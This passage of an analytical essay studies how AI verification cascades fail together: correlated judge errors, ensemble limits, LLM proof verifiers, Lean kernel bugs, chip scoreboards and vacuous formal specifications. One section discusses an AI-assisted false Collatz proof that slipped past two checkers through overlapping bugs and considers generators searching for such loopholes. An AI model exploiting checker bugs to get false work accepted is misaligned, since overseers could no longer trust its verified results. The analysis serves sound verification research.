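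Panels look more reliable when tested on planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

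Suppose half of all papers were sound, each of the others contained one such error, and no system rejected a sound paper. The best system alone would then raise reliability from 50% to 77.5%, and all the systems together would raise it to 93.5%. However, Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a cascade that rejects a paper whenever any system flags it would have the false alarms of all of them.

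The benchmark in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counts both missed defects and false alarms on clean papers, but its two collections have only 15 papers each. The paper lists false confidence as one risk, because AI reviewers detect some types of error better than others.

### Shared training or shared difficulty?

Judges can fail together because they learned the same mistake or because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli attributes very little of the panel's shortfall to difficulty. Kohli sorted the items into three bands by how much the human annotators disagreed, and gave the simulated independent judges separate error rates for each band. Shared difficulty, measured this way, explained 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall. With ten bands it explained 13.5%, and on the other data sets it explained up to about a third.

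In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, published by Future Shock, Zinner (2026) analysed existing results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median pair of models had a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.498, on a scale where zero means that they fail together no more often than their separate error rates imply. After Zinner adjusted for question difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018.

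The adjustment uses an item-response model, a standard tool in educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gᵢ(sⱼ − dᵢ)))

Here sⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is the question's difficulty, and gᵢ describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The residual is the actual result, 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. Two models have a positive residual correlation if they tend to do worse than predicted on the same questions.

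The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they define difficulty differently. Kohli measures it by disagreement among people, and Zinner infers it from the models' own results. For example, the faulty median functions described earlier return the right value but sort the caller's list in place. A programmer who knows that the list must stay unchanged would reject them at once, yet every model on a panel might accept them. Kohli would class these functions as easy, because people agree about them, and would attribute the joint failure to a lack of independence. Zinner would class them as very hard, because every model failed, and would find nothing unusual in the joint failure.

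Kohli probably understates the role of difficulty, because human disagreement measures ambiguity better than difficulty, and a few bands are a coarse measure of either. Zinner probably overstates it, because the method counts anything that all the models share as difficulty, including gaps in their training data. Fitting each question's difficulty to the number of models that failed it also pushes the average residual towards zero, whatever caused the failures.

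Kohli's comparison with people helps to separate the two causes. Kohli simulated panels of ten annotators by drawing labels at random from the human answers to each item, and these panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The draws for each item were independent, so their correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 came entirely from some items being more contentious than others. The nine models had correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 on the same items. Roughly half to four fifths of the models' correlation therefore does not appear among people, although it may still come from some items being difficult only for language models.

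Zinner then gave 1,500 new questions to ten models and found a small residual of 0.068 (95% interval 0.039 to 0.093) between models from different families. The groups of models that tended to fail together bore almost no relation to the companies that made them, and the developer was a poor guide to shared failures in Kohli's panel too.

### Why shared difficulty still limits a cascade

Even with no residual correlation, which Han's model already assumes, a cascade can let through more wrong answers than the Odds Law predicts. In the batch of median functions, half of the wrong answers were easy to catch and half were hard. Adjusting for difficulty would leave no correlation, but about 152 of the 1,000 wrong answers passed two gates, compared with the 90 that the Odds Law predicts.

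The choice of remedy depends on why the hard errors are hard. If they are hard only for models with similar training, a different kind of check, such as a test suite or a person, may accept few of them and have a low covariance with the existing gates. If they are hard for anyone who sees the same evidence, a model from another company is unlikely to help much. A more capable verifier, better evidence, or splitting the task into smaller steps that are easier to check might help more. In Rajput and colleagues' experiment, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 helped. Before adding a new gate, it makes sense to test it on a sample of the errors that all the current gates accept.

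A system can also withhold answers to hard questions, but only if it can recognise them. In Kohli's data the judges disagreed on 681 items, which included 251 of the majority's 280 mistakes. A person reviewing every disputed item could have corrected those 251, but would have had to review two thirds of the items. The other 29 mistakes were unanimous, so they could not be distinguished by the verdicts from the 290 items on which all nine judges were right.

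Models can also fail together when they all receive the same bad information from upstream. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) asked eight deployed models to find and repair corrupted material in 1,677 tasks. In one condition all eight received the same corruption, and in the other each received one drawn at random from the same pool.

| | Separate draws | Same corruption |
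|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of one model | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| Tasks on which at least four of the eight failed | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| Tasks on which all eight failed | 4.6% | 7.0% |

Sharing the corruption barely changed the first two rows but raised joint failure by half. An operator who tracked only average accuracy, or only vote results, would have missed the change that matters most to a cascade. Even with separate draws, joint failure was more common than it would be among eight independent models with the same average failure rate, which would all fail on at most 1.5% of tasks. The experiment did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, partly because the analysis departed from the planned weighting, so the size of the increase is tentative.

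Separate sources of evidence are the natural remedy here, and they worked well in Zheng and colleagues' test of access requests. However, Zinner predicted in his earlier study that changing the source of evidence would reduce joint failure more than replacing one deployed model with another, and two experiments contradicted this.

### When every model is wrong

A panel can also supply the answers. A router picks one model for each question, and a majority vote picks the most common answer. Chen points out that no system of this kind can be right when every model is wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Perfect selection can therefore improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus the share of questions that all the models get wrong. If the best model fails on 10% of questions and all the models fail together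 on 4%, perfect selection adds six percentage points.

The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all the models in a panel fail together, although people often judge panels by it. The table shows two panels of three models answering 100 questions. In both panels, each model is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on 8, so every pairwise correlation is 0.25.

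| Number of models wrong | Questions, panel 1 | Questions, panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 64 |
| Exactly one | 36 | 12 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 24 |
| All three | 8 | 0 |

Perfect selection would be right on 92% of questions with panel 1 and on all of them with panel 2. Majority voting does better with panel 1, making 8 mistakes compared with 24 for panel 2. The gap between the joint failure rate predicted from pairwise correlations and the actual rate can widen as the pool grows. Chen considers a pool in which every model fails on some of the same questions and the models err independently on the rest. As models are added, the share of questions on which they all fail levels off at the share that no model gets right, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicts that it will keep falling towards zero.

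Chen's September 2026 correction, *When every model is wrong at once, no ensemble can win*, found that none of 330 MATH-500 problems had defeated all 67 models tested, which came from 21 providers. In June, Chen had reported that all the models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.1% that the pairwise correlations predicted. The correction traced 16 of those 17 cases to faulty grading and one to a truncated answer. One reference answer, for example, read "864 inches²", which no response could match. The corrected count of 0 in 330 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

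Other apparent joint failures also disappeared. The first version of the study had reported 10 among 79 science questions from which Chen had removed the multiple-choice options. Many of those questions made no sense without the options, and for each of the 54 well-posed ones, at least one model answered correctly. The only joint failure left in any of the tests was on one of 124 questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, and raters judged that question ambiguous.

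This is the labelling problem from the estimation experiments, now appearing in real data, where correct answers marked wrong look exactly like a blind spot. Chen found the cause by examining the questions every model had missed, since it could not be identified from the pairwise statistics. Some of Kohli's 51 all-wrong items may have a similar explanation. The general argument about pairwise correlation still holds because it is arithmetic, but the 67 models are no longer an example of it on mathematics problems.

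### Choosing an answer and checking one

Chen's limit depends on how often no model produces the right answer, whereas a cascade's ceiling depends on how often every gate accepts a wrong one. Either can happen without the other. If no model answers a question correctly, a system that must pick one of their answers will be wrong. A cascade may still reject every candidate, because a model can detect a gap in a proof without being able to fill it. The question then goes unanswered, but the cascade's reliability doesn't fall, because it counts only accepted answers.

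Conversely, a pool can make a poor cascade even if each question is solved by at least one of its models. Suppose the same models serve as gates and all accept the same tenth of the generator's errors, perhaps because even models that would have solved the problem alone accept a wrong answer when it is argued fluently. The earlier ceiling of 90.9% then applies to a generator that is right half the time. The count of 0 in 330 also comes from 67 models, many of them small and cheap. A cascade would use only a few of them as gates, since requiring all 67 to accept would reject many correct answers.

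In a system that both generates and checks answers, adding generators that solve different problems raises the share of questions it could answer correctly, and adding gates with different weaknesses raises the reliability of the answers it returns. After the correction, the best model alone solves 98.8% of the problems in MATH-500, so generators are no longer the bottleneck there, and perfect selection could add at most 1.2 percentage points.

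Even where a larger gain is available, the system has to recognise which answer is right to achieve it. Before the correction, Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models, and none did measurably better than always using the best model. Those routers saw only the question, whereas a verifier also sees the proposed answer. How much of the available gain the system achieves then depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones.

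## Observation: cascades in mathematics and software

Some systems that write mathematical proofs already work as cascades. They return a proof only if a language model reads it several times and finds no serious fault. Developers of formal proofs and computer chips also combine several checks, but their checks can run on different software or use different evidence.

### Proofs that must pass every reading

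*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school contest with six problems that require full proofs. A model writes a solution and tries to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, then lists every error and gap it can find, and the solver revises the solution. The system accepts a solution only if it passes all five verification runs.

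The system solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The models alone scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively, even when each picked the best of 32 attempts. This compares the whole system with the models alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from requiring five passes.

Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates. They had the impression that it seldom misses a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. The second claim holds for errors with a moderate α. If each run misses an error 30% of the time, five runs all miss it only 0.2% of the time, but if each run misses it 90% of the time, all five miss it 59% of the time. Huang and Yang also ran Gemini and Grok at a temperature of 0.1. In Liu's experiment, low temperatures made repeated calls much more alike, although long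 chains of reasoning may leave more room for runs to differ.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran the verifier 64 times on each proof instead of five, again using one model as both generator and verifier. For each problem, the search starts with 64 proofs and 64 verdicts on each. Each round selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and writes eight separate revisions of each, one for each of eight critiques of that proof. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 verifier runs, or after 16 rounds.

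Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. All 20 fully solved problems had a proof that passed all 64 runs. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs. Assuming no other proof passed all 64 runs, the graders found no false acceptances. But with only 20 accepted proofs, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

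A search like this gives a verifier more chances to accept a wrong proof than a single answer does. Each round can write 512 new proofs, so 16 rounds can produce more than 8,000. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem and one in 1,000 of its wrong proofs has an α of 0.97. About eight proofs would then have this α, each with a 14% chance of passing all 64 runs, so the chance that at least one passes would be about 70%. The results suggest that such errors were rarer, but the evidence is weak because only four problems remained unsolved.

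The way Shao and colleagues trained the verifier could also strengthen a blind spot. To label new proofs without experts, they ran the verifier several times and used further model calls to check each fault it reported. If none was confirmed, they labelled the proof correct. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones. The labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but if every run misses the errors in a proof, the proof is labelled correct and the next verifier learns to accept those errors.

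### Accepted answers to open problems

The verdicts are very different for harder problems. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia's verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and marked the other 12 as ambiguous.

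| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but beside the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Valid and on the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Survivor reliability was therefore 31.5% if any valid answer to the question as written counts as correct, and 6.5% if the answer must address what Erdős meant. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 answers that met the stricter standard include solutions that already existed. Feng and colleagues count nine such solutions.

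Survivor reliability can be low even with a good verifier, because few answers to open problems are right in the first place. Nobody graded the answers to the 488 problems that the verifier filtered out. If we count one rejected answer per problem and assume that all of them were wrong, then 9% of answers were valid before checking, α was 22% and Λ was 4.6. A verifier of that quality would raise the share of valid answers from 50% to 82%. If a tenth of the rejected answers were valid, β would be only 56% and Λ would be 2.4. These figures describe the agent's internal checking as a whole, so they don't measure how one verdict relates to the next.

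The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Most of the mathematicians who graded in the first round were not specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly. Of the five mathematicians who graded one of the model's early answers to problem 1051, four accepted it and one rejected it because of a step described as standard. They still disagreed after discussing it.

Better proof checking would not have caught the 50 valid but irrelevant answers. A perfect judge of logic would have rejected the 137 flawed answers and kept the other 63, of which only 13 (21%) addressed the intended question. Most of the mix-ups arose because a technical term had several accepted meanings and nobody had given Aletheia the database's conventions. In problem 75, the database had correctly copied the wording from Erdős's paper, but that wording was wrong. A verifier that reads only the stated problem lacks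 the information to notice such an error, which is the information limit that Aksu derived.

### Proof checkers with different bugs

Formal proofs avoid most disputes about logic. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

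Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Recompiling the same files can't expose a logical error that the compiler misses, but it guards against a faulty or dishonest report. Running several independently written checkers on the exported proof gave stronger evidence. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because a proof can add an axiom that assumes the result, and a kernel would accept the steps that follow from it.

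A case from July 2026 shows why one checker is not enough. Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one expression, while nanoda inspected it but accepted it because it was missing a different check. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had ported that part of the code.

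An honest mistake would almost never fall into both gaps at once, so the two checkers' errors could look independent on ordinary proofs, but this proof fitted both gaps. A generator that searches for loopholes can get a false proof past both checkers through even a small overlap between their blind spots, however low the average correlation between their errors is. Whether any such search took place here is unclear. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug, which its developer had already fixed. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being told to.

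Breitner responded to a run of such bugs by building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug, so he used AI to translate the checker into Rust, as con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, argues that Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to have the same bug. Both con-leche and con-ron accepted the Riemann proof.

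The two checkers still share some assumptions. Their guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own correctness proof. These shared assumptions give much less reason for doubt than the similar training of two language models, because each is explicit and other people can examine it.

### The statement that every checker shares

All the checkers take the same theorem statement as given, even if their code is very different. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, shows how easy it is to get a statement wrong. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of this version could pass. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it passes every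 checker but establishes less than people think.

Xena also looked at 290 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the main theorem would have been wrong for about 13% of the papers. More proof checkers would not have helped, because the proofs of the lesser results may all be valid.

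This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Other theorems are harder to state. The statement in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

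A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved. But the check is then no evidence that the written argument is valid, since an AI translator may have repaired or replaced a faulty step.

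### Chip tests with a common blind spot

Chip designers simulate a design under many tests, and a program called a scoreboard compares its outputs with the predictions of a reference model. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) studied four components of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. A language model had inserted 564 one-line bugs, and 241 passed every test. The researchers removed duplicates, harmless changes, bugs that the tests never triggered and cases they could not analyse, which left 68 candidate escapes.

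Each component has between 4 and 12 tests, and a bug escapes only if it passes all of them, so the tests form a cascade. But all the tests for a component use the same scoreboard. The pulse generator's scoreboard never measures the delay before a pulse, and it skips any pulse whose period is wrong without reporting an error. The scoreboard for a data link compares the bytes sent and received but does not check the timing of the signal that selects a device. Another test would miss the same bugs unless someone changed what the scoreboard compares.

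Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues added a check that used different evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the specification with a record of the chip's internal signals during the passing tests, looking for contradictions. It detected the effect of the inserted bug in 55 of the 68 cases. The model then wrote formal assertions about how the chip should behave. A bug counted as confirmed only if an assertion failed on the faulty design and a proof tool showed that the same assertion always held on the original.

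This confirmed 41 of the 68 candidates as escapes. Some of the other 27 may violate no written requirement, so the true number of escapes lies between 41 and 68. When the model had only the specification and the signal names, its assertions caught 11, so most of the benefit came from showing it what the chip had done during the tests. The bugs it missed included several that removed a behaviour, such as an alarm that never went off. Litvak's AI peer reviewers also missed deleted information.

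The new check would not work as an automatic gate without further preparation, because it also reported contradictions in all four original designs and would have rejected them all. The documentation did contradict the designs, so these reports were accurate. Of the 167 assertions that reached the proof tool, 86 also failed on the original design, many for the same reason. The experiment used the original design to filter these out, but a real project has no bug-free version to compare against, so an engineer has to judge each failure.

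The counts do not give a false-accept rate for real bugs. The bugs were artificial, the researchers removed duplicates only from those that had passed, and each test ran with a single random seed. OpenTitan normally uses more seeds, which might catch some of the 68.

### When the specification is wrong

Suppose that the specification for the median function requires only that at least half of the list be no larger than the result and at least half be no smaller. For a list of even length, either of the two middle elements meets this requirement, as does the correct median, so the faulty function that returns one of them satisfies the specification. A proof checker will accept this function, and so will a test suite derived from the specification and a language model that compares the function with the specification. All three gates have α = 1 on this error, even though they work differently.

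In general, the blind-spot mass w of such a cascade is at least the share of the generator's errors that satisfy the specification. A specification that is too strict rejects correct answers instead. If it rejects all of them, as the misstated Fermat theorem rules out every proof, β is zero. Formal verification does not detect either fault. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains that formal verification compares a program with its specification and gives little help in judging whether the specification matches what someone intended.

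Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much this matters for programs that language models write in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny program can use an "ensures" clause to state what its result must satisfy. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated 1,640 programs for HumanEval's short tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any ensures clause, and 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

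The other proofs were not necessarily empty, because the 1.9% excludes any useful requirement written directly into the clause. It includes any named requirement, even one that is always true. The method's example prompt contained no ensures clauses, so the model was following its instructions. Even without these clauses, Dafny proves some things, such as that the program terminates.

Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, but only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed an extended set of tests, so at least 355 of the accepted programs failed them. α is therefore at least 96% and Λ at most 1.04. In practice, Dafny's acceptance was almost no evidence that a program worked as intended. These rates describe the system's final output, because the system repaired programs that Dafny rejected.

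Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires every component to have an ensures clause tied to a specification. They tested it on two sets of tasks in the language Rust:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

Weak specifications are one likely cause of these failures, but mistakes in the tests or in translating the programs into Rust could also contribute. A second proof checker would not help with failures caused by weak specifications. On the VeriContest tasks, Vempaty and colleagues applied stricter checks to the 1,316 programs that had passed both the proof checker and the hidden tests. One check was whether the specification would reject wrong outputs. Only 535 programs (41%) passed. Many of the others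 may work correctly, but their proofs guarantee less than the task asked for.

A gate can catch a specification error only if it draws on something other than the specification. Hidden tests written from the original request do this, as does a second specification by someone who has not seen the first. Different writers may still make the same errors where the request is ambiguous, as many of the Erdős problems were.

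### Missing labels and comparisons

Success also affects which cases get reported and checked. The Riemann hypothesis drew dozens of volunteers within a day, but Xena notes that nobody has systematically run the same checks on many of OpenAI's Lean files. The olympiad results come from only a few contests. Huang and Yang's three models all attempted the same six problems, so their successes are not independent.

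To be 95% confident that at least 99% of accepted answers are correct, experts would have to grade a random sample of 299 and find no errors. DeepSeekMath-V2's olympiad results include only about 20 accepted proofs, and the Erdős study has 200 graded answers.

The three mathematical systems have no published measurements of survivor reliability after one pass, two passes and so on. Such measurements would show how much each further gate added. DeepSeekMath-V2's search already produces most of the data needed. If experts graded a random sample of its proofs, the earlier counting formula would give estimates of mₖ and hₖ for every k up to 64. The sample would have to be drawn from all the proofs in the search, because a sample of only those that passed every run would not show how many errors the earlier runs removed.
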